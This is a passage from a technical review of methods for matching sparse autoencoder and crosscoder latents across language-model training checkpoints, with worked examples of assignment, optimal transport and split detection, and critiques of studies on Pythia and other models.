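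The median profile moved by 8.6 units between the first two trained checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, and later by 3.6 units over the same number of steps. Simple classifiers would not have revealed this, because their median accuracy at separating set A from set B was already 99.8 per cent at the first trained checkpoint, which left almost no room to show further change.

The record also shows that normalising activations can make a weakening response look stronger. Over training, the raw response shrank for 148 of 169 concepts, but the standardised response grew for 144 because the neurons' usual spread had also shrunk. Wilam therefore uses the standardised numbers to identify neurons and the raw numbers to measure strength.

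The profile works only for concepts that the researcher has named in advance, and Wilam tested it on one model and one programming language. It also identifies neurons by number, so it can follow a concept through one training run but can't compare runs with different seeds. Wilam argues that neurons are the only units one can follow between checkpoints without training a second model. Dictionaries do add their own errors, but the profile shows only that the set of neurons responding to a concept has changed, not whether a feature moved onto different neurons or a new feature replaced it.

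A clear profile can also appear before its neurons have much effect on the loss. At the first trained checkpoint, after 4.2 billion tokens, the two draws already agreed on 84 per cent of the neurons that responded most to a concept. But on the 16 concepts that Wilam could test, removing those neurons raised the loss by a median of only 0.06 nats more than removing random ones. The median was 0.40 nats for the neurons that responded most at the end of pretraining.

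## Matching fingerprints across checkpoints

Once a researcher has a fingerprint for every latent at two checkpoints, she can compare each earlier latent with each later one and record the results in a similarity matrix S. The entry for earlier latent u and later latent v might be the correlation between their activations. She then needs a rule for turning the matrix into a list of matches, and different rules can give different lists.

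### From a similarity matrix to a list of matches

Here is a small similarity matrix with invented numbers.

| | Later P | Later Q | Later R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Earlier B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Earlier C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The simplest rule is nearest neighbour, which matches each earlier latent to the most similar later one. A and B are both matched to P, and C is matched to Q, although a similarity of 0.20 is hardly a match. Matching each later latent to the most similar earlier one gives a different result, with P and Q both matched to A, and R matched to C.

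Mutual nearest neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. Dravid and colleagues used this rule to find Rosetta neurons. Only the pair A and P passes. B loses its match with P, despite a similarity of 0.85, because P is slightly closer to A.

Hungarian assignment considers the whole table at once. Among all the one-to-one matchings M, it finds the one with the highest total similarity:

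$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(u,v) \in M} S_{uv}$$

The best matching here pairs A with Q, B with P and C with R, for a total score of 1.80. Any matching that pairs A with P totals at most 1.35. The algorithm therefore pairs A with its second-best match so that B can be paired with a close one, which may or may not be right. It also pairs C with R, despite a score of 0.15, because it matches every latent when the two dictionaries are the same size. Researchers therefore add a minimum score for a match. With a cut-off of 0.5, C would count as having died and R as newly born.

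Stecher and colleagues ran the Hungarian algorithm on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and then rejected matches below 0.5. Applying the cut-off last can lose good matches. Suppose two earlier latents and two later ones have these similarities:

| | Later 1 | Later 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Earlier 2 | 0.48 | 0 |

The similarities of the diagonal pairs add up to 0.90 and those of the crossed pairs to 0.96, so the algorithm selects the crossed pairs. Both crossed pairs fall below the cut-off, so the researcher reports two deaths and two births, even though one latent had an excellent match. Setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero before the assignment prevents this error.

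Following a latent through more than two checkpoints means chaining these matches, and the errors accumulate. Stecher and colleagues' series has five transitions between step 1,000 and the end of Pythia's training. If the matching missed 10 per cent of unchanged latents at each transition, only 59 per cent would appear to survive. In the 160-million-parameter model, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. A matcher that missed 16 per cent of unchanged latents at each transition could produce the 43 per cent even if none had changed, but the error rate would have to be much higher to explain the 0.6 per cent. Small changes can also accumulate along a chain, so five successive matches with a similarity of 0.9 are compatible with no similarity between the first latent and the last. Matching the first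 and last checkpoints directly is a useful check on both problems.

### Optimal transport with births and deaths

Optimal transport doesn't require one-to-one matches. Each latent has an amount of mass, and a plan P specifies how much of it moves from each earlier latent to each later one. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes a version called soft matching, which gives every unit in a network the same mass and finds the plan with the lowest total cost. If the two networks have the same number of units, the best plan is a one-to-one matching. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the cost can be any measure of dissimilarity.

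*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* sets a latent's mass to its energy, so latents that contribute more to the reconstruction count for more. Energy equals average squared activation when decoder directions have length one. The cost of moving a unit of mass between latents with similarity s is 2(1 − s).

Both versions scale the masses to add up to 1 in each dictionary and require all of the earlier mass to be assigned to later latents, which can give misleading matches when a new feature appears. Suppose two latents have equal energy at the earlier checkpoint and stay unchanged, while a third latent with the same energy appears. Each old latent's mass falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the plan has to move the remaining 1/6 from each to the new latent. It therefore shows both old latents turning partly into something unrelated.

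The remedy is to let some mass stay unmatched at a price λ per unit. With masses a and b for the earlier and later latents, the objective becomes

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{u,v} c_{uv}P_{uv} + \lambda\Big[\sum_u \Big(a_u - \sum_v P_{uv}\Big) + \sum_v \Big(b_v - \sum_u P_{uv}\Big)\Big]$$

where no latent may send or receive more than its own mass. Mass left over at the earlier checkpoint is a death, and mass left over at the later one is a birth. Moving one unit costs c and saves 2λ, so mass moves only where c is below 2λ. With a cost of 2(1 − s), this means that s has to exceed 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.5 amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. If every latent has the same mass, the result is a Hungarian assignment with the cut-off built in, which would keep the 0.90 match in the example above.

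When energy is used as the mass, a feature can die partially. A feature that fades to half its strength keeps a quarter of its energy, so three quarters of its mass counts as a death in the plan. But if all activations grow during training, births will appear everywhere in the plan, so the researcher has to put the two checkpoints on a common scale before computing it.

### Splits and merges

Suppose an earlier latent for plural nouns has an activation of 1 on 10 tokens in the reference set. At the later checkpoint, one latent has an activation of 1 on 6 of those tokens and another has an activation of 1 on the other 4. The cosines between the parent's activations and the children's are

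$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{6}} = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77, \qquad \frac{4}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{4}} = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$$

With a cut-off of 0.7, the researcher wrongly reports that the plural feature survived and that a new feature appeared. If she adds the children's activations, she gets 1 on all 10 tokens, which matches the parent exactly.

A merge is the same calculation as a split, but in reverse. If two earlier latents cover 6 and 4 tokens and one later latent covers all 10, the report will list one feature as surviving and the other as having died.

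| Rule | Split | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from the earlier latents | Parent goes to the 6-token child | Both go to the merged latent |
| Nearest neighbour, from the later latents | Both children go to the parent | Merged latent goes to the 6-token parent |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | Only the 6-token child has a match | Only the 6-token parent has a match |
| Hungarian assignment | Only the 6-token child can have the parent | Only the 6-token parent can have the merged latent |
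| Transport weighted by energy | 60 per cent to one child, 40 to the other | 6 units from one parent, 4 from the other |

Running nearest neighbour in both directions is therefore a cheap way to find candidates for both kinds of change.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves the general form of this result. When a latent splits into parts that never overlap, each part's cosine with the parent is the square root of its share of the parent's energy, and the transport plan gives each part exactly its energy share. But allowing unmatched mass can bring back the original problem. With λ at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.7 again, and the plan leaves the 4-token child unmatched. A split into many parts is even harder to detect, because each of n equal parts has a cosine of 1/√n with the parent. With a cut-off of 0.5, a split into five equal parts looks like one death and five births.

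Testing sums of latents solves this for both splits and merges, but a plain sum is too strict. If the 4-token child activates at only 0.5 on its tokens, the cosine of the sum falls to 0.96, although the tokens are the same. Giving each child its own positive weight restores the cosine to 1, but it also makes false matches more likely. If 32 latents are active on every token, a parent with 10 tokens has up to 320 possible contributors, and a weighted sum of latents that are each active on just one of those tokens can reproduce almost any pattern. The researcher should choose the latents and weights on one half of the reference set and test them on the other.

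Optimal transport can also detect absorption, which other rules can miss. Suppose that in the earlier dictionary, a plural latent activates at 1 on 10 tokens and a "dogs" latent activates at 1 on 2 of them. Later, the plural latent no longer activates on those 2 tokens, and a combined latent activates at √2 there. Hungarian assignment finds two close matches, with similarities of 0.89 and 1. The transport plan moves 8 units of mass from the plural latent to its successor. The other 2 units, the absorbed part, go to the combined latent, which also receives 2 from the old "dogs" latent. The paper proves this only for four latents in isolation, and in a full dictionary other latents compete for the same mass.

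### A test with a frozen model

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of how a matching rule can affect a result. The study trains an SAE on a frozen language model, Pythia-160M. The checkpoints are saved copies of the SAE, so all the change between them comes from its dictionary. The results are not direct evidence of how a language model's features develop, but they show how matching behaves when the source of the change is known.

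The SAE has 2,048 latents and reads the 768-dimensional activations at layer 6. Yang trained two versions for 20,000 steps each, a TopK version with 64 active latents per token and a version with an L1 penalty. Each latent's fingerprint was its activations on 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text labeled by part of speech. Yang also gave each latent a purity score, which is the share of the 100 tokens that activate it most strongly that have the most common label among them. A latent with no preference for any part of speech would score about 0.22.

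The theory behind the study concerns when clusters can form. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to the data, with all its cluster centres starting at one point and a precision β that grows as the clusters become tighter. The centres can separate once β exceeds

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{max}}$$

where λ_max is the variance of the data in its most variable direction. Yang argues that the latents then have to choose among a shared set of directions, and that small random differences decide which latent goes where. This is the "lottery" of the title.

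Yang tested whether early purity predicts final purity by comparing latents by index. This is reasonable because all the copies come from one SAE's training run. In the TopK version, the rank correlation with final purity was 0.03 at step 46 and 0.16 at step 261, when clusters were beginning to form. It reached 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The top tenth of latents at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth with 0.47. The correlation stayed between 0.26 and 0.41 for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, and grouping latents by how common their tokens were didn't remove it.

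The early ranking is therefore informative, but a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The score also doesn't show which part of speech a latent responds to most, so a latent that changed from nouns to verbs could keep the same purity. The result also isn't strong evidence for the theory, which predicts only a positive correlation, something most gradual processes would produce. In the study's experiments with small transformers learning modular addition, all 15 runs crossed the critical precision within 60 steps. Twelve learned the general rule only hundreds or thousands of steps later, and the three without weight decay had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

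The study also used Hungarian matching to pair latents by their activations instead of by index. At step 46, when the correlation by index was close to zero, the correlation between matched latents was about 0.30, but the matching itself produced this correlation. A final latent that is active mostly on nouns is paired with the early latent whose activity happens to lean most towards nouns, so both have high purity even if they have nothing else in common. The same problem affects any property that depends on activations, such as how broad a latent is. If a researcher matches latents by activations and then reports that matched latents keep their breadth, that result is partly due to the matching.

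Yang says that subtracting the floor of 0.30 recovers the correlation by index. That can't be true at every step, because at the last step both methods compare the SAE with itself and give 1, so the subtraction would give 0.70. It is safer to report the floor alongside the result.

### Why the decoders matched so well

Yang also matched latents by decoder direction. The average cosine between the random starting dictionary and the final one was 0.895, so by that measure training seemed to have changed the dictionary very little. Matching the same two dictionaries by activations gave only 0.13 in the TopK version.

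The paper gives two reasons for the high decoder figure. First, the directions move little between the points when training resets their lengths to one. Second, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions has so many directions that any two random dictionaries would match almost perfectly.

A simple calculation contradicts the second reason. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the best match among 2,048 candidates has an average cosine of only about 0.12. One-to-one matching can't do better than that on average. Finding a random direction with a cosine of 0.895 would take roughly 10²⁷⁰ candidates.

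More likely, the decoders barely moved. A cosine of 0.895 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so most latents may have kept roughly their starting direction while the encoder changed which inputs activate them. One test is to compare each final direction with the starting direction of the same index, where a cosine of about 0.9 would mean the decoders moved little. The final dictionary could also be matched to a different random start. If that cosine is only about 0.12, dictionary size contributed almost nothing to the original match.

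*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the share of latents whose nearest neighbour in another SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.9. During training, this share rose to 0.198 for SAEs with different random starts, but fell to 0.300 for a pair with the same start and a different order of training data. That pair was identical before training, so much of its early agreement was left over from initialisation.

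The activation figure of 0.13 also needs a baseline. It is well above what random directions would give in a space of 50,000 dimensions, contrary to Yang's description, since the best of 2,048 such directions would reach only about 0.015. Unrelated latents overlap more than random directions do because activations are never negative. If two unrelated latents are each active with constant strength on 3 per cent of tokens, their cosine is about 0.03, and at 13 per cent it is about 0.13. Some latents that are active unusually often could explain much of the starting value. In the version with an L1 penalty, about half the latents were active on every token, and the starting value was 0.68. Subtracting each latent's average activation before computing the cosine, as a correlation does, removes this source of similarity.

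### Matching latents between different models

Two separately trained language models share even less than two checkpoints do, so matching their latents is a harder test. Lan and colleagues matched latents by nearest neighbour on activations, which requires both models to split text into the same tokens. They compared models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, using 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per pair in their main comparisons.

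Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so the researchers filtered them. They removed pairs whose strongest tokens were spaces, punctuation or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens. For their main results, they also removed cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20 per cent of pairs typically remained.

They then tested the pairs on the decoder directions, which the matching had not used. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score, which ignores rotations, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. They also correlated the distances between latents in one dictionary with the distances between their matches in the other, and got 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. The two dictionaries therefore have a similar overall arrangement but differ considerably in detail.

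Random pairing is a weak baseline, because pairing any latent about time with any other latent about time might beat it. Lan and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within a single topic. For 228 pairs about time in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the score was 0.59 with the original pairs and 0.05 after shuffling. The result was less clear for small groups. In one comparison of Gemma models, 21 pairs about countries scored 0.39, and shuffled pairs did as well or better 7 per cent of the time.

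These results cover only the latents that passed the filters, so they don't show that most latents have a counterpart. In the Llama comparison, only 7 per cent of pairs remained after filtering, with a score of 0.30. A high correlation between paired latents didn't guarantee a good score, since some sets with an average correlation of about 0.6 scored only 0.03. The study's two-step design would suit checkpoints well, although the study didn't look at different stages of training.

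### Semantic optimal transport

Correlation requires two latents to be active on exactly the same tokens. If one is active on "dogs" and the other on "cats", their correlation is about zero, the same as for "dogs" and "Paris". Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use the model's own activations to measure how far apart the tokens are. They represent a latent by the tokens on which it is most active, with weights proportional to its activation. The distance between latents u and v is the lowest cost of turning one weighted collection into the other:

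$$D(u,v) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\; c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here z is the activation vector at a token, c is the cost of moving between two vectors, and the marginals of the plan π must match the weights. Unlike the transport described earlier, this moves mass between tokens rather than latents. The method then matches each latent to its nearest neighbour.

For example, suppose activation vectors are single numbers, with "keys" at 0, "dogs" at 4, "cats" at 5 and "Paris" at 20. A latent that is equally active on "keys" and "dogs" has a distance of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 from one that is active only on "cats", and 18 from one that is active only on "Paris". The same tolerance can cause errors after a split, because latents for plural animals and plural tools may be close to each other even though they are never active on the same token.

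To match latents between layers of one finished model, Cao and colleagues took the vectors for both latents in each pair from the same layer, using the same tokens. This would also work for checkpoints, because taking all the vectors from one checkpoint would remove any effect of a rotation. But the choice of checkpoint would matter, since an early model may not yet place "dogs" near "cats".

A language model judged whether the written descriptions of matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar, with SAE Match and a method that uses decoder cosines for comparison.

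| Layers matched | Semantic transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |

The advantage is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2. The dictionaries for Gemma describe the output of each MLP, and those for GPT-2 describe the residual stream, where a feature can keep its direction from layer to layer. That may be why decoder directions did better in GPT-2. The test also favours the new method, because the descriptions come from the tokens that activate each latent, and the method compares those same tokens. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's loss, the three methods were nearly equal. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the losses differed only in the fourth decimal place.

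In a separate test that didn't rely on written descriptions, Cao and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded each latent's activations as a 10-by-10 grid. For example, a latent for "the first number is 5" fills one row. Volunteers who didn't know which method had made each match ranked semantic transport's matches well above those of the other methods. This is better evidence, though it covers only arithmetic latents in one layer.

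They also prove when sampling error can't change which latent is nearest. If every estimated distance is within ε of its true value, and the gap between the nearest and second-nearest latents is more than 2ε, the latent that appears nearest is the true nearest. With distances of 3.0 and 3.5, for example, errors of up to 0.2 can't change the result. The nearest latent by this distance isn't necessarily the same feature, but the gap is still worth reporting with any match because it shows which matches could change with a slightly different sample of text.

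### Shuffled baselines and planted features

Every matching rule chooses the best of many candidates, so some matches will look good by chance. To estimate how many, a researcher can shuffle the tokens in one checkpoint's fingerprints and repeat the whole procedure, including the matching. Comparing the real matches with random pairs isn't enough, because random pairs aren't selected for similarity. If 4,000 latents pass the cut-off with the real data and 200 pass after shuffling, roughly 5 per cent of the matches may be due to chance.

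A complete shuffle destroys all structure, so it is too easy a baseline to beat. A stricter version shuffles activations only among occurrences of the same word. For example, an earlier latent might respond to "keys" as the subject of a sentence and a later one to "keys" on a piano. Their similarity may come entirely from the word, in which case this shuffle would leave it almost unchanged. If two latents match because they respond to the same contexts, the shuffle should lower their similarity. The shuffles test the matching rule, while the seed baseline measures how much disagreement comes from the dictionaries.

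Researchers can use planted features to measure missed matches as well as false ones. For example, they can copy a dictionary's fingerprints, change the copy in known ways, such as renumbering the latents, splitting some into several, adding some together and deleting others, and then count how many of these changes the matching rule identifies correctly. Because the test uses only one dictionary, every error comes from the matching rule.

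A fuller test builds artificial activations from known features, trains a dictionary on them and matches the latents to the features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) did this with 256 features. None of its 200 SAEs recovered all of them, although average reconstruction error was low. Splits appeared at only one setting, with dictionaries of 512 latents, in 5 of the 20 runs. No run merged two features by the paper's definition. A researcher could extend the test by making two artificial checkpoints with known births, deaths, splits and merges between them. Errors in such a test could come from either the dictionary or the matching rule, so it helps to run the simpler test first.

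### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Matching on activations leaves open what the latents do to the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that the two kinds of similarity are related. If removing a latent changes the output only slightly, the change is approximately the latent's activation times Jd, where d is its decoder direction and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes at that layer. If J is the same for every input, the similarity between two latents' effects is

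$$s_{effect} = s_{activation} \times \cos(J d_u,\ J' d_v)$$

The paper uses one model, so it has only one J. With two checkpoints, the later one has its own J, written J′. The formula still holds after a rotation, which changes J and d together.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so two latents with an activation similarity of 0.6 can't have an effect similarity above 0.6. But an activation similarity of 0.9 doesn't guarantee a high effect similarity. If the two latents push the output in directions with a cosine of 0.5, their effect similarity is only 0.45. In a real model, J varies with the input, and the limit depends on a version of activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs where the latents have a large effect.

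Li recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass an output test. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6, so a result from one layer may not apply to another.

Checkpoint studies could do the same for a sample of their matches. Stecher and colleagues removed their long-lived latents together at each checkpoint and found that the damage to the 160-million-parameter model's predictions generally grew over training, with a dip at step 120,000. The latents kept responding to much the same inputs, but either the model came to depend on them more or their contributions became larger. The loss alone can't distinguish these possibilities or show whether the latents still favoured the same words. Recording how removing the latents changes each word's probability would show whether they did.

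## Training one dictionary on many checkpoints

A researcher who trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint has to match latents across dictionaries afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this matching by learning one dictionary from all the checkpoints at once. Latent 2,071 is then the same latent at steps 1,000 and 143,000 by construction, but it may not represent the same feature at both steps.

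### One activation, many decoders

A crosscoder reads the same token at every checkpoint. With xᵗ for the activation vector at checkpoint t, it computes

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{enc}^{t}\,x^{t} + b_{enc}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^{t} = W_{dec}^{t}\,f + b_{dec}^{t}$$

The encoder sums contributions from all the checkpoints, so each latent has only one activation on each token. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so latent i can have a different decoder direction dᵢᵗ at each checkpoint t. SAE-Track also keeps latent indices fixed, but a latent's activation on a given token can change between checkpoints.

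In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x^t - \hat{x}^t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_t \|d_i^t\|$$

The decoder directions no longer have a fixed length. Whenever a latent is active, the loss penalizes the length of its decoder at every checkpoint, so training shortens the decoder wherever it doesn't help the reconstruction. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the model represents the feature with strength s at one checkpoint. A decoder of length b in the right direction gives a loss of (s − b)² + λb at that checkpoint, which is lowest at b = s − λ/2, or at b = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a decoder of length 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.05 gets a decoder of length 0.

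For this to work, the penalty has to compute each decoder's length separately and then add the lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, that penalizing a single length computed for all the decoders together doesn't produce latents that belong to one model. If the feature has strength 1 at one checkpoint and 0.05 at another, a penalty on the joint length would leave the second decoder with a length of about 0.045 instead of zero.

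### Reading length and angle

For two checkpoints, researchers usually report the relative decoder length:

$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\|d_i^{2}\|}{\|d_i^{1}\| + \|d_i^{2}\|}$$

A value near 0 means the latent belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong at both. With more checkpoints, the length of the latent's decoder vector is plotted over training. He and colleagues explain that only the shape of that curve is meaningful, because doubling a latent's activations and halving all its decoders changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A length of 0.4 for one latent therefore can't be compared with 0.8 for another.

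The cosine between a latent's decoder vectors at two checkpoints shows how far its direction turned. This angle includes any rotation of the whole activation space, so separating that shared rotation from the movement of individual features takes a further step. Tracking the latent doesn't require aligning the checkpoints first, because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, which can rotate with its activations.

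### Pythia at 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, and 12 between steps 14,000 and 143,000. They trained on 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, a large mixed text collection. Their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents. With an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint, that comes to about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as Pythia-160M has.

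They replaced the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations and charges extra for latents that are active often. They also gave each latent a threshold θ, which its contribution has to exceed separately at each checkpoint:

$$f_i^t = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\,\|d_i^t\| > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here z is the encoder's output before the threshold. With θ at 0.1, a latent whose decoder has length 1 at a checkpoint is active there on a token with z = 0.5, but one whose decoder has length 0.1 is active only on tokens with z above 1. A latent can therefore be active on fewer tokens at checkpoints where its decoder is shorter, so its activation is not completely shared across checkpoints.

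At each of the 32 checkpoints, the crosscoder explained about as much of the variance as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Initialisation latents were present in the random network at step 0, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Emergent latents began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps, some abruptly and others gradually. In layers 0 and 1, most latents were present from the start, which fits the view that early layers mainly represent individual tokens.

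The size of the first group can depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the rows of Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix, so they needed no text, and classed 24 per cent of its latents as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because a series that starts at step 256 can't show an earlier peak.

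Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent latent's decoder directions across checkpoints. Directions from before about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those from after it. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones were still clearly similar to those from just after step 1,000.

However, emergent latents have barely formed before step 1,000, so their early decoder vectors are short and may not represent anything yet. The measure is also a projection of one decoder vector onto another, so unless both have length one, it is small for a short vector at any angle. The near-right angles are therefore weak evidence that established features changed direction. The later similarity is more convincing because it is well above that of random directions.

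### Lifetimes and the probe check

Ge and colleagues defined a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder vector has a norm above 0.3. Most emergent latents had lifetimes above 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end has a lifetime of 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. One that forms at step 3,000 can reach only 59 per cent. The result suggests that most emergent latents formed by about step 2,000 and lasted nearly to the end.

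Counting checkpoints instead of steps gives a lot of weight to early training. A latent that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 scores 9, while one that lasts from step 47,000 to the end scores only 8. Whether a latent passes the 0.3 cut-off also depends on its arbitrary scale, unless the researcher first divides its lengths by their maximum. Ge and colleagues did this for their plots, but their definition of lifetime doesn't include it.

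To check that decoder length measures how strongly the model represents a feature, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a given latent was active. If the model doesn't yet represent the feature, the probe should fail and the decoder vector should be short. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents for Pythia-160M, the correlation between probe error and decoder length averaged −0.87 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

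This is good evidence that length rises and falls with how readable the feature is. It doesn't show that half the length means half the strength, since any two curves that change at about the same time will correlate highly. The labels also come from the crosscoder, so the check can't show whether the latent corresponds to one feature or a mixture of several.

The researchers then looked at when different kinds of latent form. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which respond when a sequence of tokens repeats, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did latents that are active throughout a particular kind of passage. A language model also rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent latents in Pythia-160M, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites varied contexts. More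 complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns statistics and only then builds most of its features. Early in training, its predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest value those frequencies allow. They also summed the allocated capacity of all latents, using a formula equivalent to that of Masip and colleagues. The total fell and then rose around the turn, ending at about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. That calculation compares decoder lengths between latents, so it depends on the latents' arbitrary scales. The evidence from the model's predictions doesn't depend on those scales, but it doesn't show that features were absent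 while the model learned the statistics.

### From latents to task performance

Ge and colleagues also asked which latents help the model with subject-verb agreement, induction, and completing sentences with the right name. For agreement, they compared a sentence x with a version x̃ in which the subject's number is switched. Let m be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. In simplified form, a latent's contribution at checkpoint t is

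$$\big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\;\big(\nabla m^t \cdot d_i^t\big)$$

The first factor is how much the latent's activation depends on the subject's number. The second is how much the latent's direction favours the right verb at that checkpoint. The researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two sentences because the model isn't linear.

For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the first important latents to appear in Pythia-160M responded to plural nouns, and one of them specialised in plural subjects. The next latent responded to compound subjects and to phrases like "near the desk", and the two after it marked where such phrases end. Each of these last three was the largest contributor at different points in training, so how the model solved the task kept changing.

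Removing a few dozen of the top latents disrupted the tasks throughout training. Keeping only those latents restored performance on agreement and induction, but not on the name task, which probably needs many more. These ablations link the latents to behaviour much more directly than their labels do. But a latent's contribution can change because later layers have changed, even if its decoder stays the same. The ranking also averaged contributions over all 32 checkpoints, which favours latents that matter for a long time.

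### When a feature begins to matter

*Crosscoding Through Time* instead starts from a task, subject-verb agreement. It trains separate crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from one-billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models. Each crosscoder has 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The paper uses checkpoints where accuracy on the task jumped or the activations changed sharply. For Pythia, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

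The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is how much removing it shifts the model's preference from the right verb to the wrong one, measured in log probability. The paper estimates this with gradients and computes each checkpoint's share:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^t = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^t|}{\sum_s |\text{IE}_i^s|}$$

| Latent in Pythia-1B responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
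| The word piece "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the most important latents tended to detect particular words or word pieces, while those that were most important later more often detected grammatical groups. Pythia's accuracy barely changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The two checkpoints shared many important latents, but many others mattered at only one of them. OLMo showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens.

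To validate the measure, the researchers removed the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the actual damage at the two checkpoints. For Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on phrases like "The granddaughters of every customer", the ratio of damage between the checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE, but only 0.32 with relative decoder length. Decoder length correlated slightly better than RelIE in a few OLMo comparisons. The test mainly confirms that the gradient estimates agree with real ablations, and shows that a latent's decoder length can be a poor guide to its importance for a task.

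RelIE doesn't show the sign or size of an effect. A latent with an effect of −0.4 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.4 at the later one scores 0.5, although it went from working against the right answer to supporting it. Effects of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same score as 0.1 and 0.3, which is why the paper set a minimum effect for some of its analyses.

The crosscoder was also less accurate at the later checkpoints. In the Pythia triplet, replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. This is partly because the early model already predicts poorly, so reconstruction errors raise its loss less. But a feature could seem unimportant at the end of training because the crosscoder didn't capture it well there.

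In the multilingual BLOOM model, some latents that were important early in training responded to only one language, such as one for the main verb in English sentences. Later, more of the important latents responded to several languages. The overlap among each language's ten most important latents dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the others, and most of those Hindi shared concerned punctuation.

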